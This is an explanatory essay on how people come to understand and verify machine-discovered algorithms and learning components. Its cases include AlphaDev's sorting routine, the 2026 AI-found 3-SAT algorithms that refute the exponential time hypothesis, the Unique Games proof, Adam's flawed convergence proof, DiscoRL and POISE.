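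*AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, DeepMind's announcement (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), describes one step in the sorting code as something that "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". It can also look like a mistake to an experienced programmer. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023) ran DeepMind's published code on 3, 1, 2 and got 2, 1, 3. Every instruction was readable, but the code covered only the last two steps and was correct only if an earlier step, which was missing, had put two of the numbers in order.

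A few tests can prove that the complete routine is correct. It contains no fixed numbers and only compares its inputs with one another, so it treats 3, 1, 2 exactly as it treats 50, −4, 7. Ullrich and Hack (2024) conclude in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that a routine of this kind is correct for all inputs if it sorts the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3.

However, those six tests don't cover ties. Suppose we change step 3 so that it outputs B as the smallest number only if m > B, instead of m ≥ B. The routine still passes all six tests, because m and B are never equal in them. But it turns 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2. Both m and B are 1, so neither swap instruction does anything, and the register for the smallest number still holds A, which is 2. Someone who knows why the copy was unnecessary can foresee this error, because the argument works only if m is strictly less than B. Neri (2023), in *Shorter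 and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, counts 13 patterns for three numbers once ties are included, and passing all 13 proves the routine correct.

Neri also improved on AlphaDev's result. Mankowitz and colleagues had reported a brute-force proof that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. Neri wrote a program with 15 instructions, and one with 14 that uses a loop, by using kinds of instruction that AlphaDev's search did not include. Ullrich and Hack's exhaustive search supports the figure of 17 for the restricted set of instructions, a condition that the original claim had left out.

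Fewer instructions did not always mean more speed, either. In every benchmark Neri reported, AlphaDev's routine took 6% to 29% longer than his plain 18-instruction version. Ullrich and Hack explain that modern processors can copy between registers by relabelling them, with no calculation, so removing a copy saves little. This is probably part of the reason. DeepMind's changes to a standard C++ library did speed up sorting by up to 70% for five items, and by about 1.7% for more than 250,000. But when Justine removed the short routines from her own sorting program, it ran about 7% faster on her computer. People fully understand why AlphaDev's routine is correct, but they still have to measure whether it is faster on a given machine.

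Ullrich and Hack's search needed no neural network. It found a shortest routine for sorting three numbers in 97 milliseconds on a notebook computer, while AlphaDev took six minutes on specialized hardware. They also listed all 5,602 shortest routines that pass the six tests. These use only 23 different combinations of instructions, so many of them are the same routine with steps reordered or registers renamed.

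### What made some programs explainable

A program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. The packing function with eleven branches is much longer than c14 but was easier to understand, because its choice depends on one number per bin. c14's choice also depends on the order of the bins, and so on how earlier items filled them. The difficulty depends on how many things a person has to keep track of at once. AlphaDev's routine has three values and 13 patterns, few enough to check by hand.

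An admissible set with hundreds of thousands of vectors is too large to study one vector at a time, but if it is symmetric, a much shorter list of vectors generates the rest. Symmetry also helped people explain Strassen's seven-product scheme for multiplying matrices.

A discovery is also easier to understand when it fits into an existing theory. People who studied AlphaDev's routine already knew what each step of a sort should achieve, so they could justify the missing copy with one inequality. For cap sets, mathematicians already knew how to turn a better admissible set into a better bound. Bin packing had no existing theory for items with a minimum size, and Herrmann and Pallez had to work out which features of the problem mattered before they could explain the functions.

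These cases support a modest version of the claim about searching over code, which is that code is easier to experiment on than a network's weights because people can delete a branch or change a threshold and see what happens. But people have recovered algorithms from the weights of small trained networks, and c14 shows that even three readable lines can require experiments to explain.

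## An algorithm proved correct before it was understood: 3-SAT in 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found an algorithm for 3-SAT that was faster than a standard hypothesis of computer science allows. Anthropic published a similar algorithm the next day. Each came with a machine-checked Lean proof, so the hypothesis was disproved before outside experts had worked through the reasoning. Those experts published what they learned over the following days and weeks, leaving a record of how they came to understand the result.

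### 3-SAT and the exponential time hypothesis

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. Each condition, or *clause*, joins up to three variables or their negations with "or", and all the clauses must hold at once:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula. Setting b to true and d to false satisfies this one, whatever a and c are. We can also count the satisfying assignments. Each of the three clauses rules out two of the sixteen possible assignments, and no assignment breaks two clauses, so ten remain. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is zero.

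With n variables, brute force tries all 2ⁿ assignments, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The best earlier algorithms took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or about 400 billion for 100 variables, but each added variable still multiplied the work by a fixed factor.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that every 3-SAT algorithm follows this pattern. Their *exponential time hypothesis* states that, for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest formulas. Other researchers used it to argue that many other problems are also slow to solve. Lance Fortnow gives examples in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If the hypothesis were true, no algorithm could find k points in a network that all link to one another much faster than by trying every group of k points.

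OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables and m clauses in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The first factor is a polynomial, which hardly matters next to an exponential. The exponent in the second factor is n divided by √(log n) / log log n, up to a constant. This divisor grows without limit, so for any fixed δ > 0 the exponent falls below δn once n is large enough, and the hypothesis is false. But the divisor grows extremely slowly. Ignoring the hidden constant, it is about 1.4 for a million variables and 2.8 for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. Anthropic's algorithm has a bound of the same form.

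### Counting where the formula splits

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the method from the main text of OpenAI's paper using only school-level polynomials. They begin with an easy case, in which 100 variables fall into two groups of 50 and no clause mentions variables from both groups. We can then count the satisfying assignments of each group separately and multiply the two counts, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this because their clauses connect all the variables.

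The algorithm therefore works with a family of altered formulas, one for each value of a parameter T. At T = 0 the formula is the original one, and at certain other values it splits into groups. The total the algorithm computes is a polynomial in T, and a limited number of facts about a polynomial determine all of it. The algorithm collects these facts at values of T where the formula splits, then uses them to calculate the total at T = 0, where it doesn't. The speed-up comes from this idea. Karatsuba's multiplication method also recovers a polynomial from a few well-chosen values.

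Dias and Lima's example has two clauses, (x or y) and (y or z). With 1 for true and 0 for false, each clause scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, so the second clause's score is 1 − (1 − y)(1 − z). Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight assignments and adding the results gives 5, the number of satisfying assignments.

Now let the second clause contain (1 − T)y + Tz in place of y. The total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the formula splits into a part on x and y, which has three satisfying assignments, and a part on z, which has one. The total is then 3 × 1 = 3, which matches 5 − 2T.

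The slope at T = 1 is the one other fact needed to determine the straight line. Moving T away from 1 brings y back into the second clause, but the slope is still easy to compute. At T = 1 the second score changes at the rate −y(1 − z), in which y and z appear in separate factors. Two assignments of x and y with y = 1 satisfy the first clause, and one value of z makes 1 − z equal to 1, so the slope is −(2 × 1) = −2. The line's value at T = 1 is 3, so its value at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5.

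In a formula with many links between groups, no single parameter setting removes them all. The algorithm lets clauses in one group depend on the other groups only through a few summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group. It tries every combination of summary values, and with each combination fixed, the groups are independent again.

The polynomial also has a much higher degree than in the example. The algorithm first uses older techniques to rewrite the formula so that each variable appears at most three times. If the mixtures of variables have degree R in T, the total then has degree at most 3nR, and the algorithm needs about that many facts. It gets them by computing many derivatives (the slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on) at each splitting point. To do this, it must go through sets of variables that can be as large as the number of derivatives, so the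 running time rises quickly.

The hardest part of the proof is a design that keeps all these running times small at once. R is roughly √log n and the number of splitting points is roughly log n / log log n, so the number of derivatives at each point is a shrinking fraction of n. There are about √log n / (log log n)² groups. This number grows without limit, so each group contains a shrinking fraction of the variables. Searching one group then takes time 2 to the power of about n(log log n)² / √log n, and the other steps take no longer. An appendix to OpenAI's paper proves the announced bound, which is slightly faster, by combining tables of numbers along a network.

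Anthropic's algorithm also combines tables. Majdoddin (2026) describes its core problem in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. There are K tables, and each pair shares a string of bits. Each setting of all the strings picks out one number in every table, and the task is to multiply these K numbers and add up the products over all settings. The algorithm rewrites the requirement that tables agree on their shared bits as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, each of which can be calculated quickly in its own order. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the merged tables.

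Each extra level of this process squares the number of tables, K, and divides the running time's exponent per shared bit by √2. After L levels, log K has grown by a factor of 2^L and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of √(2^L), so the exponent is proportional to 1/√(log K). If K grows as a power of the formula's size, this accounts for the square root of the logarithm in the running time.

### The first three days

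Someone still had to check that OpenAI's formal statement expressed the intended result, and Szeider published such a check on 27 October in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The statement was correct, but its bound was weaker than the one OpenAI had announced. The weaker bound was still subexponential, so the machine-checked proof was enough to refute the hypothesis. The exact running time that OpenAI announced still depended on the written proof.

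Szeider also calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than brute force. The version in OpenAI's main text tries every assignment if there are fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The version in the appendix does the same for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a formula large enough to benefit from either version.

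Predicting where a method fails is the first of the four working tests of understanding, and Szeider passed it within a day of the announcement. But the calculation needed only the settings in the paper, so someone could work out these thresholds without knowing why the method succeeds above them. Szeider also did not judge whether the proof was correct.

Anthropic posted its paper on Hexagon, an online repository, where it has the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". A Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The second label is a frank admission of partial understanding for a paper whose result has a formal proof. It does not identify the parts that people understood, so outsiders cannot tell which of the four tests the researchers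 could have passed.

By 28 October, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof, aiming for simplicity rather than the best possible bound. Fortnow had not checked OpenAI's proof, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast", and he recommended starting with O'Donnell's paper. Simplifying a method is the third working test, because to shorten an argument by giving up some speed, a person has to know which steps make the result true and which only improve the bound.

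O'Donnell also mentioned that Bernardo Subercaseaux, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, had observed that the algorithm could speed up a much broader class of computations. So people had started on the fourth test, applying the idea to a new problem, two days after OpenAI's announcement.

### Finding the limits

People soon understood the method well enough to prove what it could not do. In Dias and Lima's example, the weight of y in the second clause is 1 − T, so the link disappears at T = 1. A weight of degree R in T can be zero at no more than R settings, so the algorithm can cut any one link in this way at only a few of them. Dias and Lima used this to show that at least one splitting point must leave most links in place, and that point takes many steps to process when the formula is tangled. In their model of the algorithm's running time, the simpler form of the main-text method needs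 at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some fixed c > 0, on almost all random formulas with more than three clauses per variable.

Their limit does not apply to the tables in the appendix or to a more elaborate form of the method, which replaces clauses with equations based on error-correcting codes, so it explains the dial idea better than it explains the announced bound.

Dias and Lima also traced the constants hidden in the appendix's proof. If the number of clauses per variable is bounded, the proof guarantees no gain over brute force until the number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion binary digits to write down. Szeider's threshold is much smaller because it marks the size above which the algorithm stops trying every assignment, which is well before the proof shows that it saves any time.

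Majdoddin did a similar calculation for Anthropic's algorithm, then tried to improve it. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original bound beat the best earlier algorithms only above about 2^33858 clauses. A series of changes, each with a proof, lowered this threshold to about 2^420, or 10^126, which is still far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm that merges tables in the same grid-like way can gain on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, counting only the main term of the running time.

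The second working test is foreseeing the effect of a change, and the bound at 2^6000 covers changes that nobody has yet made. But Majdoddin reports that Claude models searched for and developed the proofs, ran the calculations and drafted the text, while Majdoddin chose the questions and approved every statement. The paper shows that a person working with Claude could pass the test, but how well that person would do alone is less clear.

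### New problems and shorter proofs

Subercaseaux's observation became a full paper on 10 November, *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026). The paper is about an imaginary computer that may guess at every step and succeeds if any series of guesses works. An ordinary computer can imitate t steps of such a machine in 2^O(t) steps by trying all the guesses. The usual translation into 3-SAT does not improve on this, because it needs about t log t variables. Even with the new algorithm, which divides the exponent by √log t, the exponent is t√log t, which is larger than t.

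Strassle and Subercaseaux avoided this by cutting the machine's run into short periods. They arranged for the machine to use only one block of each memory tape during a period, and they described each period with its own small circuit. The machine could move between blocks in many ways, but few enough to try them all. Each way gives a set of constraints with only about t variables in total.

These constraints are more complicated than 3-SAT clauses. Strassle and Subercaseaux could use them because they noticed that the OpenAI and Anthropic theorems also cover constraints that each involve up to n^(9/10) of the n variables. They obtained a simulation that takes 2^O(t/√log t) steps, which settled a conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Lipton. This is strong evidence for the fourth test, since they had to know which features of the algorithm the new problem needed.

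The same reasoning indicates where the algorithm does not help. If translating a problem into 3-SAT takes about n log n variables, the new exponent is at least n√log n, and the algorithm gains nothing over a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. Fortnow's example is the travelling salesman problem, whose translation needs too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds the same obstacle for several problems that ask for a connected set of points in a network, because the natural way to express connectedness takes about n log n variables. The obstacle may not be permanent, since Strassle and Subercaseaux got around a similar one.

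Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that most results that had relied on ETH need only a small change. They used a weaker hypothesis, proposed by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990, and proved it equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm that takes 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this claim, because n / √log n is eventually larger than n^(1−ε), however small ε is. For example, ETH ruled out any 2^o(n) algorithm for deciding whether three colors are enough for a network of n points, and Stearns and Hunt's hypothesis still rules out any that takes 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps.

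Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an elementary, self-contained refutation at the end of November. It is 18 pages long, while OpenAI's proof is about sixty. Mazor and Pass wrote that they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into formal proofs, but that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own. If so, they did more than shorten the original text, and their paper is the best evidence so far for the third test.

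Some of OpenAI's proof remained unexplained. The company had arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to verify and study it. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis that it refuted. Williams said in November that one piece seemed radically new and that its meaning was unclear. Shorter proofs refute the hypothesis by reasoning that people understand, but they don't necessarily explain every idea the model used, and an idea they leave out may be the most useful one elsewhere.

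### The Unique Games proof

In another case that month, a Lean proof had at first provided much less understanding. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is hard to find better approximate solutions than a standard method gives. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October, among its 372 results. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, began reading it that night, and her husband quoted her reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

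She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask OpenAI's model Astra what one central construction was supposed to do, and Astra combined claims from all over the paper to answer. She could tell that the proof relied on a new recursive code, which she called "some alien craziness", but not why it could use certain earlier work despite known impossibility results. She suspected there might be another proof using a more natural code. Although she was a leading expert and the proof had been formally verified, she would probably have failed all four tests at that point.

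Comparing one evening's reading with five weeks of work by many people would be unfair. Work on understanding the proof was under way by 30 October, when Aaronson posted about a talk by Moshkovitz on it. But the first days were very different. O'Donnell and Kintali had simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within two days, while Moshkovitz first had to find out what the Unique Games paper claimed.

Experts probably understood the 3-SAT result faster because its central idea was simple enough to demonstrate with three variables and much of the rest relied on familiar tools, such as recovering a polynomial from its values. The result also overturned a hypothesis that a field had used for 27 years, so many experts had a reason to study it at once. Few machine-made results will get as much attention. When Aaronson (2026) heard the news, he wrote that people were still struggling to digest the earlier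 machine-made results.

The case shows that understanding can follow a verified result within days or weeks if the core is simple and enough experts care. It gives little reason to expect the same for an obscure result, or for one with no simple core. The delay did no harm because the algorithm offered no practical advantage on real formulas. People could have been using a practical algorithm for a month before Mazor and Pass published their proof.

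## Why machine-designed learning components lack exact specifications

The specification for sorting takes one sentence and covers every allowed input, so anyone can check a machine-found routine against it. It is much harder to write a specification for an activation function, the nonlinear function applied inside a neural network.

ReLU, a common activation function, outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. It is easy to prove that a program computes this formula, but the proof doesn't show whether networks learn better with ReLU than with another activation function, which is what a designer wants to know. The natural specification, that networks with ReLU train well, is too vague to prove.

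### What "trains well" leaves open

No new curve can do at least as well as ReLU on every task and better on some, so we can't make the phrase exact by requiring this. For every task where the new curve does better, there is another where it does worse by the same amount. Suppose a ReLU network and a network with the new curve learn from the same yes-or-no examples and get 70% and 80% of unseen cases right. A second task has the same training examples but the opposite answer to every unseen case. Both networks learn exactly what they learned before, so they now score 30% and 20%.

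Failing the mirror-image task doesn't matter, because tasks like that don't occur in the real world. But to exclude them, a specification would have to define which tasks do occur, and nobody knows how to do that.

An exact specification would also have to fix the size of the network, the length of training and the other components, because the ranking of candidates can change with any of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, compared twelve activation designs in a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Swish, a curve found by automated search, ended training with a slightly higher loss than ReLU, 1.847 against 1.838. But when each curve was used inside a gated layer, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input, Swish had the lowest loss of the twelve designs, 1.789 against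 1.803 for ReLU.

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* that swapping a module can also change the best learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's steps. Their search therefore adjusts the learning rate along with the modules.

An optimizer is no easier to specify. We might require it to bring the loss below some level within a set number of steps, but that level depends on the model and the data, and a low loss is only a stand-in for useful behavior. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of changes to how a language model weighs earlier words against one another. One change raised the loss only 2.4% above the standard model's but lowered average accuracy on twelve tests by 16 percentage points.

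A sorting routine returns its output at once, so people can check it against the specification. People judge an activation function or an optimizer by how the trained model behaves, but they have to choose the component before that model exists.

### Replacements and new functions

Some learning components do have an exact specification, because they replace a function that people already use. A faster kernel for multiplying matrices must give the same result as the slow one, within a tolerance that allows for rounding. In ordinary 16-digit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. A kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer and still be correct. The specification is that the new output f(x) stays within a set distance of the reference output r(x) for every allowed x.

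Luo (2026) made a check of this kind in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* after rewriting Disco103, a machine-found rule for training game-playing agents, in a different programming framework. On shared inputs, the relative difference between the two versions' outputs was at most 0.0016%, and the agents' weights after an update differed by at most 0.00027. This was a test on a sample, not a proof, but the original's outputs gave a definite right answer to compare with. Any evidence collected about the original also applies to a replacement that passes.

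Other components compute something new. A new activation function, layer design or training rule has no reference output to check against, so people can only train models with it and compare the results.

Jeong and colleagues' search needs both kinds of check. A language model first designs a network for a task and then divides its code into modules, and the reorganised network must produce the same outputs as the original. The language model then writes up to eight alternatives for each module, and the search ranks combinations of these alternatives by briefly training each combination. The final networks beat published designs on 11 of 17 tasks. Changing modules lowered the error from 45.1% to 38.7% on a task with images projected onto a sphere, but did not improve results on two other tasks. Jeong and colleagues could not have used an equation to predict which tasks would benefit.

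Proving that a program implements an optimizer's formula exactly does not show whether the formula is a good way to train a model.

### What people can still prove about a new function

A component without a full specification can still have properties that people can state exactly and prove:

- *Correct gradients.* ReLU², a curve from an automated search, squares the output of ReLU. Its slope is 2x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Training goes wrong if the program returns any other slope, and calculus settles the matter for every input.
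- *No access to future tokens.* A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the earlier ones. If a faulty layer let it see later tokens, it would score superbly in training and fail when it had to write new text. People can rule this out by tracing which inputs each output depends on.
- *Symmetry.* A layer that processes a set of objects should give the same result in whatever order they arrive.
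- *Stability bounds.* The slope of ReLU is never more than 1, so it can't widen the gap between two inputs. ReLU² can, because its slope keeps growing. If each layer widens gaps by at most 10%, then 28 layers widen them by at most 1.1²⁸, or about 14 times.
- *Convergence on convex problems.* A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips in which an optimizer could get stuck. People can often prove that an optimizer approaches the bottom.

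These properties rule out some bad components but don't guarantee a good one. The function that returns x unchanged has a correct gradient of 1, doesn't depend on other tokens, treats its inputs the same way in any order, and never moves two inputs further apart. It is still useless as an activation function because it is linear.

People can also build a guarantee into the search. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* describes a search for training rules within a family called Mirror Learning, in which every rule has theoretical guarantees. The search could vary only the part of the rule that the guarantees leave open. Earlier searches with little built-in structure had not beaten the best hand-made rules, so the restriction may also have helped the search find better rules.

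In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and his colleagues address a related problem with trained networks: nobody can write a formula that defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. They propose starting with what the whole system must do. For instance, a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from obstacles, and engineers can work out from this what the network inside it has to do. This approach helps less with an activation function, because the function may be used in thousands of systems and affects each of them only through training.

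A partial specification may still be enough to rule out a failure that someone has thought of and can define exactly. The proofs about 123 software libraries showed only that certain programs would not crash, which was useful even though they didn't show that the programs' output was right. Similarly, a proof that a layer can't see future tokens permanently removes one cause of misleading scores. But none of the five properties describes what a model learns, so proving them doesn't help with an unwanted change in what it learns, which is the failure that matters most for alignment.

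### Adam's wrong proof

The optimizer Adam shows that a component's usefulness can depend little on a proof about it. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba designed Adam by hand and published it in 2015 with an incorrect proof that it converges on convex problems. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) puts the Adam paper's citations at nearly 250,000, among the most of any scientific paper.

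For each weight x, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

x ← x − α · m/√v

Here α is the step size, and β₁ and β₂, both below 1, set how slowly past values fade from the averages. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise get. The convergence claim is that, over a series of losses, one per step, Adam's average loss is in the long run no worse than that of the best fixed choice of x.

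Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, first published in 2018, found a counterexample with a single weight between −1 and 1. The loss is a straight line at every step, and its slope repeats the pattern C, −1, −1, with C greater than 2. The slopes in each round add up to more than zero, so the best choice is x = −1. Take C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. Once the averages have settled into a cycle, the moves in each round, in units of the step size, are:

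| Slope | √v | Adam's move | Move of plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −3 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +1 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +1 |
| Total | | +0.68 | −1 |

Adam drifts to x = +1, the worst point available. The large slope makes √v large, so Adam divides that slope by almost its own size. By the next step, v has lost most of the large slope's contribution, so Adam barely shrinks the two small slopes.

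The table also shows the error in the proof. Kingma and Ba had assumed that √v/α never decreases, so the effective step size never grows. Here √v falls from 2.86 to 1.31 in one step. Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected optimizer, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. All three slopes are then divided by about 2.86, and the total is −0.35, in the right direction. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) showed that Reddi and colleagues' proof for AMSGrad also contained an error, because it treated unequal settings as equal, and gave a new proof.

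In practice, people set β₂ much higher than 0.1. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and Meta and DeepSeek used the same values for Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. Reddi and colleagues had a counterexample for every pair with β₁ below √β₂, including this one. In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty extended the result to every choice of β₁ and β₂, with slopes that never exceed 3. They also proved the result for AdamW, the variant used to train Llama 2, and for the newer optimizer Muon.

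With GPT-3's values, the three-step pattern is nearly harmless. By Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, Adam then goes the wrong way only if C lies between 2 and about 2.003, and the average loss in that range is at most about 0.002 too high. Rare, large slopes are worse. If the slope is 200 once every hundred steps and −1 otherwise, Adam with the same values still drifts to +1, and the average loss ends up about 2 too high.

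Adam remains more widely used than AMSGrad, according to Heilman and Mohanty, even though AMSGrad has the better guarantee. People had relied on Adam's results, not its proof. Even a correct proof would have had little bearing on large neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Adam can also still succeed despite the counterexample, which fixes β₁ and β₂ first and then picks a problem on which Adam fails with those values. Heilman and Mohanty cite other work showing that if the problem is fixed first, people can choose β₁ and β₂ so that Adam converges.

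The theory still mattered. Users had already seen Adam fail on some tasks, such as those with very many possible outputs, and the counterexample pointed to a likely cause, informative gradients that are large but rare. Users could then identify which data might cause problems and which setting to change, since a larger β₂ makes the influence of past gradients decay more slowly. A proof assistant would also have rejected the false step in 2015, but that would not have shown whether to use Adam.

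### How well improvements carry over

People judge new functions by their results, so it matters whether results from one setting hold in another. Narang and colleagues tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a model with 223 million weights, keeping all other settings the same. Most brought no real improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes, ones that made the model larger or slower, or ones developed in the same code base they used.

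The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search derived from the ordinary Transformer, was one of the disappointments. Its final loss was 1.863, worse than the standard model's 1.838. It did better on a test of language understanding, about the same on translation and much worse on summarizing news articles, where it scored 10.8 against 17.8.

Coding errors or unsuitable settings could explain some of Narang and colleagues' results. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was right. They also tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the first attempt, and neither matched the standard model. This makes poor tuning a less likely explanation, although the evidence covers only one design.

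Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 19 newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion weights. They trained the standard model three times to see how much its score varied by chance. After correcting for the 19 comparisons, they found only two significant improvements. One of these, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts. Normalization steps keep the numbers in a layer within a workable range, but HybridNorm places some of them where they are known to let variation build up with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24.

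Encouragingly, all seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion weights still beat the standard model, though their ranking changed greatly. One of them, ReLU², beat the standard model by half a point at 1.2 billion weights, which was not significant after the correction, and by 0.9 points at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger standard model only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven changes look somewhat better than they are. People designed most of the 19 changes, so the study provides little direct evidence about whether machine-found components transfer better or worse than human-designed ones.

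### DiscoRL: a training rule with no formula

Adam and ReLU² have short formulas that people can reason about, but DiscoRL, a method from Google DeepMind, produces a learning rule that is a neural network. The rule is for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. People usually write the rule that updates the agent's weights from this experience.

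In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues replaced that rule with a second network, the meta-network. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent's outputs to move towards. Some of these predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the search can give them one. At first the meta-network is random and its targets are not useful. Many agents learn from it in parallel, each in its own game, and the system calculates how small changes to the meta-network's weights would have affected their rewards. It then adjusts the weights to increase those rewards and repeats the process. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and people can use the meta-network to train new agents.

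The evidence that this rule transfers is stronger than for most machine-designed components. The first version, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it on two other collections of games, then added those collections to the search to produce Disco103. Both versions did well in three games that neither search had used, including NetHack and Sokoban. The rule also worked for agents with many more weights than those in the search, and it improved as the search included more games.

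Independent tests have given mixed results. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed method that DeepMind made famous in 2015. Each method trained five new agents on each of six games. Disco103 scored higher in Qbert, with an average of 874 points to DQN's 409, and slightly higher in Seaquest, but DQN scored higher in the other four games. In Breakout, Disco103 averaged 1.55 points, hardly more than the 1.42 of an untrained rule, while DQN averaged 9.18. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read 128 numbers from the Atari console's memory, whereas the original agents were large networks that took the screen image as input and trained for far longer. The tests therefore don't contradict the *Nature* results, but they suggest that the rule's advantage depends on the kind of agent it trains.

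Luo calls the machinery inside Disco103 an "uninspected black box" and studied it experimentally. The rule keeps an internal memory from one update to the next. In a simple game of catching a falling object, agents still learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo kept erasing the memory, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. One line of algebra is enough to answer a similar question about Adam. If every gradient is k times as large, m and √v are too, so the step m/√v doesn't change, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that programs add to √v. For Disco103, Luo had to train agents at each scale, and the results varied between games.

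Another of Luo's experiments shows how easily an effect of the surrounding set-up can be mistaken for a strength of the rule. When Luo reversed the controls in the catching game, Disco103 seemed to recover much faster than DQN. But DQN was using a different-sized store of past experience, which still held examples from before the change. With stores of equal size, DQN did slightly better.

### POISE: training rules for language models

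POISE, a system from Fudan University, searches for rules that people can read. In Xia, Zhang and colleagues' (2026) *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, it starts from GRPO, a standard rule for training language models to reason. For each maths problem, the model writes eight answers, and each receives a reward r. GRPO then calculates

A = (r − μ)/σ

where μ is the average reward of the eight and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. A language model proposes changes to this rule, writes the code, trains a model with it, and records an explanation of the result for use in later proposals.

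The main search covered GRPO and 63 variants, all on one model with 1.5 billion weights and 5,000 training problems. The overall score on six sets of maths problems rose from 47.8 for GRPO to 52.5 for the best variant. On one of these sets, the 30-problem AIME 2025 competition, the number of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 to 13. After weighting, those five extra problems account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained. The search used the same overall score to choose between variants, so the best variant's score is probably too high.

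POISE's explanations need as much care as its scores. Xia and colleagues credit part of the improvement to "analytic-variance scaling", which replaces σ with

√(average of r² − μ²)

As defined in the paper, the new scaling is the standard deviation written in a different way. It differs from GRPO's only when the eight rewards are almost equal, where GRPO adds a small constant and the new rule sets a minimum. The variant that introduced it also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a setting that encouraged less randomness. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may come from the combination. Since the scaling is almost the same as GRPO's, it may have contributed little.

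The other main change, validity masking, has a clearer rationale. Suppose a badly formatted answer earns −1, a well-formatted wrong answer 0 and a correct one 1. If seven answers are badly formatted and the eighth is well formatted but wrong, the average is −7/8, so GRPO rewards the wrong answer for being above average. Validity masking calculates the average from the well-formatted answers only, so the wrong answer is no longer rewarded. People can check this argument for any set of eight answers, but measuring how much the masking helps a model learn mathematics still requires experiments.

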